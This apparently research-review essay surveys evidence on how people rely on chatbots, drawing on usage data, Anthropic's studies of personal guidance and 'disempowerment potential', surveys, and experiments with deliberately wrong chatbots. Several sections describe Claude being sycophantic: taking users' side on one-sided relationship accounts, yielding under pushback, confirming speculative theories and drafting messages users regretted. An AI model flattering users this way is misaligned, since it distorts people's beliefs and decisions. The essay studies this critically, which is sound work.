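Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025. It includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness. OpenAI classes a request as practical guidance, rather than seeking information, if the answer depends on who is asking. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same for every runner of a given age and sex, but a training plan has to suit the individual runner. Users therefore can't simply check the answer to the most common kind of request against a reference book.

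Making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of Americans' work messages to ChatGPT in early 2026, more than any other activity (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). The figure counts requests, so a manager who wants ChatGPT to choose a plan counts the same as one who wants objections to a plan she has already chosen.

Some of the changes over time may be misleading. The share of messages unrelated to work was 73% in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and 67.8% in September 2026 in the new series, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people have gone back to using ChatGPT for work. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months, so the two series aren't directly comparable. The new series also leaves out company accounts and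 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so some of the fall in work and programming may be due to people moving to those.

Researchers outside the AI companies have also started collecting conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gathered a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, from 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share them. A language model sorted 3.4 million of these conversations into 28 subjects. Health was the largest, at one conversation in ten, and rose to about one in eight at around 5 and 6 a.m., when few doctors' surgeries are open. People who volunteer their chats may well be less private than most, so the true share of sensitive subjects could be higher.

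### People who ask what they should do

OpenAI's topics put requests for a curry recipe in the same category as questions about the capital of Peru, and neither involves a decision that matters much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for people making more important decisions. The researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own personal lives, leaving out requests for facts or general opinions. It found about 38,000 such conversations, or 6% of the filtered set.

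Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The remaining quarter covered personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. Some of the questions were serious, including some about medicine doses, infant care and immigration.

A 6% share of conversations could mean that a much larger share of people ask for guidance at some point. If someone has 50 conversations a year and each has a 6% chance of being a request for guidance, the chance of at least one such request is about 95%. The real share of people who ask must be lower, because some never ask and others ask often, but it is probably far above 6%.

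The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the answers were sycophantic. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated 9% of all guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships came up much more often than spirituality, so they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, roughly a third of the total.

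Typically, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or interpreted ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because the user asked it to. The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret, since people disagree about when respect for someone's faith becomes flattery. The 91% of conversations without sycophancy did not necessarily contain good advice, because a chatbot can be frank and still be wrong.

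When users pushed back against what Claude had told them, the sycophancy rate was 18%, compared with 9% when they did not. Some of that difference comes from the definition. Giving way under challenge is one of the things that counts as sycophancy, and Claude can't do it if nobody challenges it. But the result is still awkward for anyone who hopes that users will protect themselves by arguing. In early results from the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, which used the same tool, pushback tended to occur in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. It seems likely, then, that some users got a frank answer, argued with it and ended up with their own opinion back. That isn't reliance, but they may have left more certain of it. (Experiments on sycophancy, in a later section, test this.)

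On Anthropic's figures, pushback explains hardly any of the extra sycophancy in relationship advice, though Anthropic suggests it helps explain it. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others. If sycophancy is nine percentage points more common when users push back, this difference adds only about half a point, and the gap to explain is 16 points. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect on relationship advice, something else must be responsible. My guess is the one-sided stories users tell, which Anthropic also mentions, but people tell one-sided stories about their bosses too, so these may not explain the gap either.

 

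Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It collected ways that users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and made up relationship problems that included them. The model in training gave two responses to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should behave.

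To test the new training, the researchers took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. The test is hard because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. But it measures how well a model recovers from earlier sycophancy, not how often it becomes sycophantic in the first place. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models, so the company can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

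### Conversations that could distort judgement

An earlier Anthropic study looked for more serious problems in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to values they don't really hold or to actions that go against their values. After a filter removed purely technical conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of the rest from "none" to "severe" on all three.

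| Kind of distortion | What it might mean for someone thinking of quitting their job | Mild potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude gives them a false idea of which other jobs would suit them | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | They start to put job titles or pay above the creative work they care about | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | They send a cover letter, drafted by Claude, that hides their real motives | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 6,000 |

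In a sample of this size, the severe rates come to roughly 1,150, 700 and 250 conversations. Suppose a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the potential for reality distortion is rated "none". If it confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats, the potential is rated "severe". The rating describes only a risk, because the user may have ignored Claude and gone to the doctor anyway.

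Rates this low are hard to measure with a classifier that makes mistakes. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those errors would make up about two thirds of all the severe ratings. For action distortion, one such error in 6,000 would account for every severe rating. The classifier could also miss real cases, which would make the measured rates too low. Anthropic compared its classifiers with human labels, but detecting an error rate of one in 2,000 takes many thousands of labelled conversations. The severe rates are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

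The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. The rate of disempowerment potential was about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 6% for society and culture, 5.6% for health, 3% for law and government, and close to zero for software. Severe potential was also more likely when users were vulnerable, were attached to Claude, depended on it to get through the day or treated it as an authority (some called it "Master"). However, one model rated both the users and the risk from the same text, so an alarming conversation could have raised both ratings.

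Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and mostly accepted the reply. Claude did not usually push them in a direction they resisted. In the reality cases, users often brought a speculative theory and Claude confirmed it, with words like "EXACTLY". In the action cases, Claude commonly wrote a complete script, such as a message to a partner or a relative. Users' acceptance of these replies looks like Shaw and Nave's cognitive surrender. But in the reality cases the idea often came from the user, which fits better with the "smart mirror" account, in which people steer the chatbot towards the answer they want.

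In a separate analysis of chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, Anthropic found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the average chat. This was true of all three kinds of distortion. But ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgement or had taken an action that wasn't really theirs. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, with comments such as "you made me do stupid things".

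Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them were the exception, and went on rating their chats highly. A plausible reason is that someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may take any setback as further proof of it, whereas a hurtful message soon gets a reply.

The way Anthropic found these cases could also have produced some of the pattern. It could tell that people had acted only if they wrote about it afterwards. Those who had sent a message often came back to complain, and people who are complaining tend to give low ratings. Those with new beliefs announced them with phrases like "you've opened my eyes", and people that thrilled tend to give high ratings. Someone who sent a message Claude had written, was pleased with how it went and never mentioned it would not appear in the figures.

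Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the Claude chats that users rated. Anthropic doesn't know why. People may be bringing more personal problems to Claude, or they may have changed which chats they rate.

### Who sets the direction

The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford was one of the three outside groups that used Anthropic's tool in 2026. It studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, all from personal accounts. Anthropic could check the work for accuracy, privacy and confidential information, but otherwise had no say over the findings.

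According to Anthropic's account of the project, the lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect other people or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such tasks for themselves and give AI the ones that don't matter much. People were most likely to delegate consequential tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Yet in nearly three quarters of conversations the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word.

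The SALT Lab's numbers are compatible with those in the disempowerment study, although the two seem to describe different populations. At most about 1 in 700 conversations in the disempowerment study had severe potential of any kind. The SALT Lab found that users did not set the direction in more than a quarter of conversations, and that group could easily include the severe cases. Most conversations are about subjects such as software, study and business, whereas the worrying ones are concentrated in subjects such as relationships, which make up a small part of Claude's traffic.

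Users can also direct Claude and still be misled. Suppose a tenant tells Claude to write a firm letter to her landlord, then cuts a paragraph and softens the ending. She has directed the work and adapted the result, but if the letter cites a law that doesn't apply and she never questioned it, she has also relied too much on Claude. The lab found that people who direct Claude vary in how much they understand of what it produces. Similarly, a user who asks for a message breaking off contact with his brother is in charge of the conversation, but Claude is helping him do something he may regret.

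The two totals also don't show whether people keep control when it matters most. Just over half of conversations were consequential and just under three quarters were user-directed, so at least a quarter of all conversations must have been both. But up to half of the consequential ones could still have lacked the user's direction. The lab's figure for consequential conversations also depends a good deal on how strictly Claude applied the definition, since even an ordinary email to a colleague affects someone else and could count.

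The lab also found that friction between people and Claude was common and often useful. People saw Claude's response, realised they had worded their request badly, and got a better result when they tried again. Pushing back on relationship advice seems to make the answers worse. This is probably because someone who asks for a spreadsheet can usually see whether it is the one they wanted, so their corrections are informative. Someone who objects to a judgement about their marriage may be correcting a mistake or may just dislike the answer, and Claude cannot tell which.

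### What happens after the chat

A transcript stops when the user stops typing. Someone who asked whether to resign may have resigned the next morning, forgotten about it or talked it over with a sister who said the opposite. Even a user who thanks Claude warmly may do nothing. Researchers therefore can't calculate a follow rate from these records. (A trial described in a later section did follow people for weeks after they took a chatbot's advice.)

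The records also don't show what people would have done without the chatbot, and the argument that asking replaces thinking depends on that. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it. Some told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Without it, they might have used a search engine, guessed or worried for weeks, so even an answer that was poor by a good lawyer's standards could still have left them better off.

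Most of these studies also look at each message or conversation separately. If someone asked Claude to settle one small decision every day, each transcript would look harmless, even if that person had stopped deciding anything for themselves. Anthropic says that following users over time would help, and that researchers should interview people after they receive advice.

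## What people say about their own reliance

Chat transcripts don't show whether users believed the answers, so researchers also ask people directly. Surveys include people who never use chatbots, and interviews let users explain why they ask a chatbot and how they feel about it. Both methods depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Most people can say whether they use ChatGPT, but they may not know how often they check its answers.

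### Information, news and advice

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, and reported the results in *Americans and AI 2026*. Forty-nine percent said yes when asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" The researchers then asked the chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots for particular purposes.

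| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% | 42% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% |
| News | 27% | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% |

The word "ever" makes these figures hard to interpret as a measure of reliance. Someone who once asked about a rash and ignored the answer counts the same as someone who now asks a chatbot instead of phoning the doctor.

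The 49% also leaves out some people who read AI-written answers. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so at least 11% of adults read these summaries but don't use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one.

Chatbot use has probably grown faster than Pew's figures suggest, because the 2024 question was broader than the new one. That year, 33% of adults said they had "ever used" a chatbot, which would include anyone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. Such a person would answer no to the new question.

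For news, the largest survey is the Digital News Report, for which YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford. NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that the share using chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% called AI their main source. Most people who use chatbots for news already follow the news closely. Weekly use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain, but the Reuters Institute found no increase in the United States, Britain, France or Germany.

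Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, and *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives it as 15,925. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil. Gallup's web page for the study is titled "Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch", which suggests that Pinterest, which profits from the time people spend online, was involved in some way.

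Small changes in a survey's wording can produce very different totals, and "advice" could mean which shoes to buy or whether to leave home. Pew found that 10% of American adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,058 people in 70 countries in 2025 and found that 42.8% turned to AI at least weekly for emotional support or personal issues. The countries account for some of the difference, but "personal issues" is also a much broader category. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that nearly half of 11- to 25-year-olds in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. The French privacy regulator and an insurer, Groupe VYV, commissioned that survey. Groupe VYV may have a commercial interest in public concern about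 young people's mental health, though this is no reason to think the figure is wrong.

### Trust compared with what?

Many of the people who trust chatbots least don't use them. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users (about 23% of all American adults) said a major reason they didn't use chatbots was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information, and another 30% called it a minor reason. A survey that asks only users about trust leaves these people out, so it will make the public seem more trusting than it is.

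People's stated trust in a chatbot also doesn't show how often they follow its answers. Someone may trust a chatbot in general but still reject its account of a story they know well, and others who distrust it may repeat its answer because they have no time to look further.

Other surveys compare trust in AI with trust in people, and the results depend heavily on who those people are. SpaceDaily reports that in a British YouGov poll of about 5,000 people aged 11 to 18, only 6% of those who talk to chatbots trusted them more than a real person. In CIP's survey, 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. These results are compatible, since a person can think little of politicians and still prefer a friend's advice to a chatbot's.

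The British poll also asked why young people turn to AI. Nearly 20% of those who did so said it was easier than talking to a human, and one in ten said they had nobody else to talk to. Surveys are useful for questions like this, because the reason often never appears in the conversation. (OnSide, a youth charity, commissioned the poll. It sells no chatbot, but it does have an interest in showing that young people need more places to meet.)

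### Whether people check

There is much less survey evidence on how people check chatbots' answers than on how they use chatbots. Researchers could ask people how often they open the sources behind an answer. Opening them would often be worthwhile, since most of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' news audit came from chatbots failing to find the right source. But people who don't open them may check the answer another way or already know the story from the radio.

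Checking can also mean relying more on a chatbot. Across 45 markets, 33% of people who use chatbots for news said they used them to check whether a news source was reliable, according to The Decoder's account of the Reuters Institute's findings. Someone who doubts an article and asks ChatGPT about the newspaper that published it might truthfully tell a pollster that they check what they read, even though they are relying on ChatGPT's opinion of the newspaper.

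People may also exaggerate how often they check, because careful people are supposed to. Pollsters have the same problem with voting, so Pew uses a national voter registry to check its panel members' claims that they voted. No such registry exists for people who say they verified a chatbot's answer, but a company could count how often users open the links in an answer, and researchers could compare that count with what the same users say. Until then, survey answers about checking will mostly show what people believe about their habits.

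### Trust and critical thinking

The best-known survey on whether AI users think less is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues. In it, 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mostly involve handling information, described more than 900 occasions when they had used AI at work. For each, they reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort this took compared with doing the task without AI, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. Greater confidence in the AI was associated with less reported critical thinking, and greater confidence in their own ability with more.

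EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025) reports the first result carefully, saying that workers who trusted AI more "tended to believe" that it reduced the mental effort of thinking critically. Press accounts are often less careful. Fortune (2026) described the study as linking heavy use of AI to "diminished critical thinking skills", but Lee and colleagues asked people how much thinking they had done on particular tasks and didn't test their skills. A person can put little thought into a task without becoming worse at thinking.

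The correlation also doesn't show that trusting AI made people think less, because the causation may run the other way. Someone who reads answers carelessly will miss most of the errors in them, and so will have little reason to stop trusting the chatbot.

The type of task could also produce the correlation. Suppose workers use AI for 100 routine emails and 100 contract summaries. They trust it on 90 of the emails and 30 of the summaries. They think hard about 10% of the emails and 80% of the summaries, whether or not they trust the AI.

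| | Times they trusted AI | Times they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 90 | 10 |
| Summaries | 30 | 70 |
| Thought hard, both tasks together | 33 of 120 (about 28%) | 57 of 80 (about 71%) |

In this example, trust has no effect on thinking, but anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that trust greatly reduces it. Lee and colleagues allowed for differences between tasks and between people in their analysis, but only for those they had measured, and it is hard to measure everything that makes one contract need more thought than another.

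Even if trust does reduce thinking, this needn't be a mistake, because the AI may be reliable at the task. The survey didn't measure whether the AI's answers were correct, so it can't distinguish sensible trust from overreliance. Everyone surveyed used AI, so there are only their own estimates of how much thinking they would have done without it.

Some of the study's researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant called Copilot. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the main result, which does little to promote Copilot. It may have had more influence on the remedy the paper discusses, designing AI tools that encourage critical thinking, because this suits Microsoft better than advice to use them less.

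Black Enterprise describes a larger study that observed 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada as they used AI for simulated workplace tasks. Some accepted the first response, while others edited or challenged it. Those who relied heavily on AI, especially by accepting its output unchanged, often felt that it was "doing the thinking" for them. According to the article, these choices strongly influenced people's confidence in their own reasoning. But if the participants chose how to work with the AI, their confidence could equally have influenced their choices, because people who doubted their own reasoning may have been more willing to accept the first response.

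Most chatbot users don't report harm to themselves. When Pew asked users whether chatbots help or hurt how informed they are, 58% said they help and 10% said they hurt. For creativity, the figures were 43% and 22%. Yet a survey led by the Wharton business school, reported in Fortune, found that many young people believe AI makes its users lazier and less intelligent. People may find it easier to believe this of other users than of themselves, or they may think AI makes them both lazier and better informed.

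None of these opinions is a measurement. A person who has read a clear explanation may feel well informed without being able to repeat it, as Rozenblit and Keil found with zips and flush toilets. (A later section covers tests of what people can do once the chatbot is gone.)

### Interviews with daily users

Interviews can show this unease in more detail. For *When AI Thinks for Us* (2026), published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, Zeineb Farhat of ISC Paris interviewed 45 people in France aged 18 to 25 who used ChatGPT every day. According to Petrova's *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation* (2026), each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered how participants used ChatGPT, how it affected their study or work, and how it made them feel. Farhat then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

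Participants said that having instant answers made them less likely to analyse problems deeply or evaluate sources. Many had begun to doubt their own judgement and looked to ChatGPT for reassurance, even about the wording of a simple email. One student had stopped taking and reviewing notes and asked ChatGPT instead, and said, "I don't retain much." Another participant felt "completely paralyzed" when ChatGPT went down during a work project.

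Some of these claims are more believable than others. The student surely knows whether they still take notes, but would find it much harder to judge whether their memory has become weaker, as they also said, because they may just be remembering less of what they no longer write down. They may also have picked up the explanation from the news, where people have been claiming for some time that AI is bad for the mind.

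Farhat's title uses "over-reliance" to mean depending heavily on ChatGPT. The interviews couldn't measure overreliance in the sense of accepting wrong answers, because nobody checked the answers participants received. Farhat also set out to document the downsides of heavy use, and people who spend most of an hour discussing a habit with a researcher may find more wrong with it than they otherwise would.

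Even so, several participants described benefits. They used ChatGPT for tedious jobs such as organising data or summarising dense texts, and kept the harder reasoning for themselves. When stuck on a piece of writing, they asked for ideas and built on the reply instead of copying it. They said they were more confident and creative, and less anxious about difficult tasks. This is close to what Shaw and Nave call offloading, since these users seem to have kept control of the result. The summaries are risky because someone who hasn't read the original may not notice when one leaves out the main point.

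With 45 volunteers, the study can't show what share of young people use ChatGPT in either way. It also can't show that selective use made the selective users do better. They may already have been more confident or better at their subjects, and so found it easier to decide which jobs to give ChatGPT. To find out whether selective use helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use ChatGPT selectively or however they liked, then test them on their own work.

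## Experiments on questions with a right answer

People can't say how often they accept a chatbot's mistakes, because they usually don't know which answers were wrong. Experimenters can measure this by using questions they have the answers to. By randomly assigning some people to work without a chatbot, they can also find out how well chatbot users would have done on their own. Good chatbots make few mistakes, so researchers usually have to arrange for participants to see some.

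### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave collected 9,593 attempts at puzzles from 1,372 people. In their first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory and tried seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. A third of them worked alone. The rest could also consult the secretly rigged chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that answered about half of the puzzles correctly.

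Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly selective.

People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14 (15 in the paper's summary). These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat window. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, then when people did ask, a right answer raised accuracy by about 46 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 27.

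The 79.8% overstates how far people relied on wrong answers, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that most people think of first. Someone who was going to write "10 cents" anyway was counted as following wrong advice, but didn't rely on it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. When people asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they solved at most 20% of the puzzles. On the estimate above, they would have solved up to 47% alone, so the wrong answers made them miss more than half of the puzzles they would otherwise have got right.

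Having the chatbot also made people more confident. People who had worked alone afterwards rated their confidence in their answers at 65.3 out of 100 on average, while people with the chatbot rated theirs at 77.0. The chatbot group's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about five points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not reliably less confident, which is understandable, since nobody had told them which were wrong.

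Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people did five points better than people without one. They gained 25 points when it was right and lost 14 when it was wrong, so on these puzzles any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their scores overall.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. People with a time limit and a right answer from the chatbot thus did better than people with neither. The time limit had no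 clear effect on how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

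| Puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The people with pay and feedback did better in every column. But wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 for the others, because they would have got more puzzles right without it. On average, a chatbot that is right half the time raised accuracy by about seven points among people without pay or feedback, who were trying less hard, and made no difference to people with them. The figures for no chatbot rest on a single puzzle per person, so they are less certain than the rest.

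Some people resisted wrong answers better than others. In the first experiment, someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the average person's odds of following a wrong answer. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on a two-minute intelligence test had about a quarter of the average person's odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had opened it, they were not clearly more likely to reject its answers.

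Shaw and Nave measured participants' trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have changed it. Trust is also useful when the chatbot is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on looking up information, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Persuading everybody to trust chatbots less would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

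### Learning how far to trust a chatbot

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately from pay. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions alone, mostly on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of these questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. The researchers used the fifth question to measure how much participants now relied on the chatbot.

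When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted advice 67% of the time from a chatbot that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they accepted it 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, a difference too small to draw a conclusion from. So feedback can make people selective even without extra pay. People relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw that it had been wrong.

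It isn't surprising that people learned nothing without feedback. In a trial run, students got 47% of these questions right, about the same as tossing a coin, so they had little knowledge to help them spot the chatbot's mistakes. But many people who ask chatbots questions also know little about the subject.

One of the experiments also replaced the chatbot with a person. People accepted the chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. However, the human advisers were other participants, and some argued badly. One persuaded somebody of the right answer with mistaken reasoning. People might have accepted a physics teacher's advice as often as the chatbot's.

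People adjust their reliance on an AI tool when they can see its errors, though perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so the bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable. However, they had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and may have doubted they could do it well.

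### Questions that people could decline

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred not to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues measured suspension of judgement, or declining to answer because one doesn't know enough. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six film questions on which the AI was nearly always wrong. People could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

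In Study 1a, people without the AI refused to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers replaced it with recordings of its earlier wrong answers. In that study, people without the AI refused 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with access to the recorded answers.

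Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who won 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
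| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it. The fall in refusals from 44% to 3% was in Study 1b, which tested different people, so the two results don't describe changes in one group. In Study 2, people without the AI refused to answer only 17% of the time, possibly because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

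In Study 2, again without money at stake, the share of wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% with the AI. About half of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other half from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Some people must have known the colour of the football kit, or been able to work it out, but accepted the AI's answer instead.

Putting money at stake helped a little. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often and got more answers right. But based on the figures in the table, the average participant with money at stake still lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

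Marcoccia and colleagues registered their predictions in advance: money would make people decline to answer more often, and having the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies supported the second prediction. In Study 3, money increased refusals by nine points without the AI and six points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging, because it gives no sign that people with an AI stop responding to the cost of being wrong. However, the stakes were tiny, and larger ones might have had a larger effect.

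In Study 4, the advice appeared beside each question whether or not people wanted it, much as AI summaries appear above search results. With no money at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%, almost exactly the same drop as when people chose whether to ask for advice. People seem to stop saying "I don't know" when they see an AI's answer, even if they didn't ask for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have just read a smoothly written answer need to feel less sure before they will commit themselves. But people may simply have been too confident in the AI's answers, with no change in how sure they needed to be. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI in Study 2 were 73.5% confident on average when money was at stake, so answering was the sensible choice given what they believed.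 People without it were only 37.7% confident on average but declined just 21% of the time, which suggests that they were the ones answering too readily. The researchers accept that they can't yet separate these explanations. They also didn't test what happens when the AI is usually right.

### Chatbots compared with looking things up

At home, people who don't ask a chatbot will usually look the answer up rather than work it out unaided. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with web search in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They showed 90 Americans five pairs of sport utility vehicles and asked which vehicle in each pair had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants had a search engine, and the others had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered each query in prose.

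On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and the people with the AI tool took about half as long (1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4). The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner. The question was about cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the model often gave the figure for the seats up. The researchers chose the car because of this mistake, which nobody had instructed the model to make. Accuracy on this pair was 93% with web search and 47% with the AI tool.

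On the fifth pair, all 51 people with the AI tool were right when the tool's answer was right and wrong when it was wrong. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the question unchanged, while those who got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. At the end, the two groups rated the information they had seen as equally reliable.

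Over all five pairs, the average person with the AI tool got about 4.3 right in 8 minutes, and the average person with web search got about 4.6 right in 17. Whether nine minutes are worth a third of a right answer depends on whether you are actually buying the car. The experiment took place in spring 2023, and a current chatbot would probably look the figures up on the web. The finding that people didn't query a plausible number is more likely to have lasted than the 47%. (The next section covers a second experiment, in which the researchers highlighted doubtful figures.)

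In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 participants nine questions each over three rounds, on subjects such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Participants could watch the original sources, short news videos that contained the answers, and about two thirds also had an assistant running Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some of these people, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, but the researchers had instructed it to give plausible false answers in the third.

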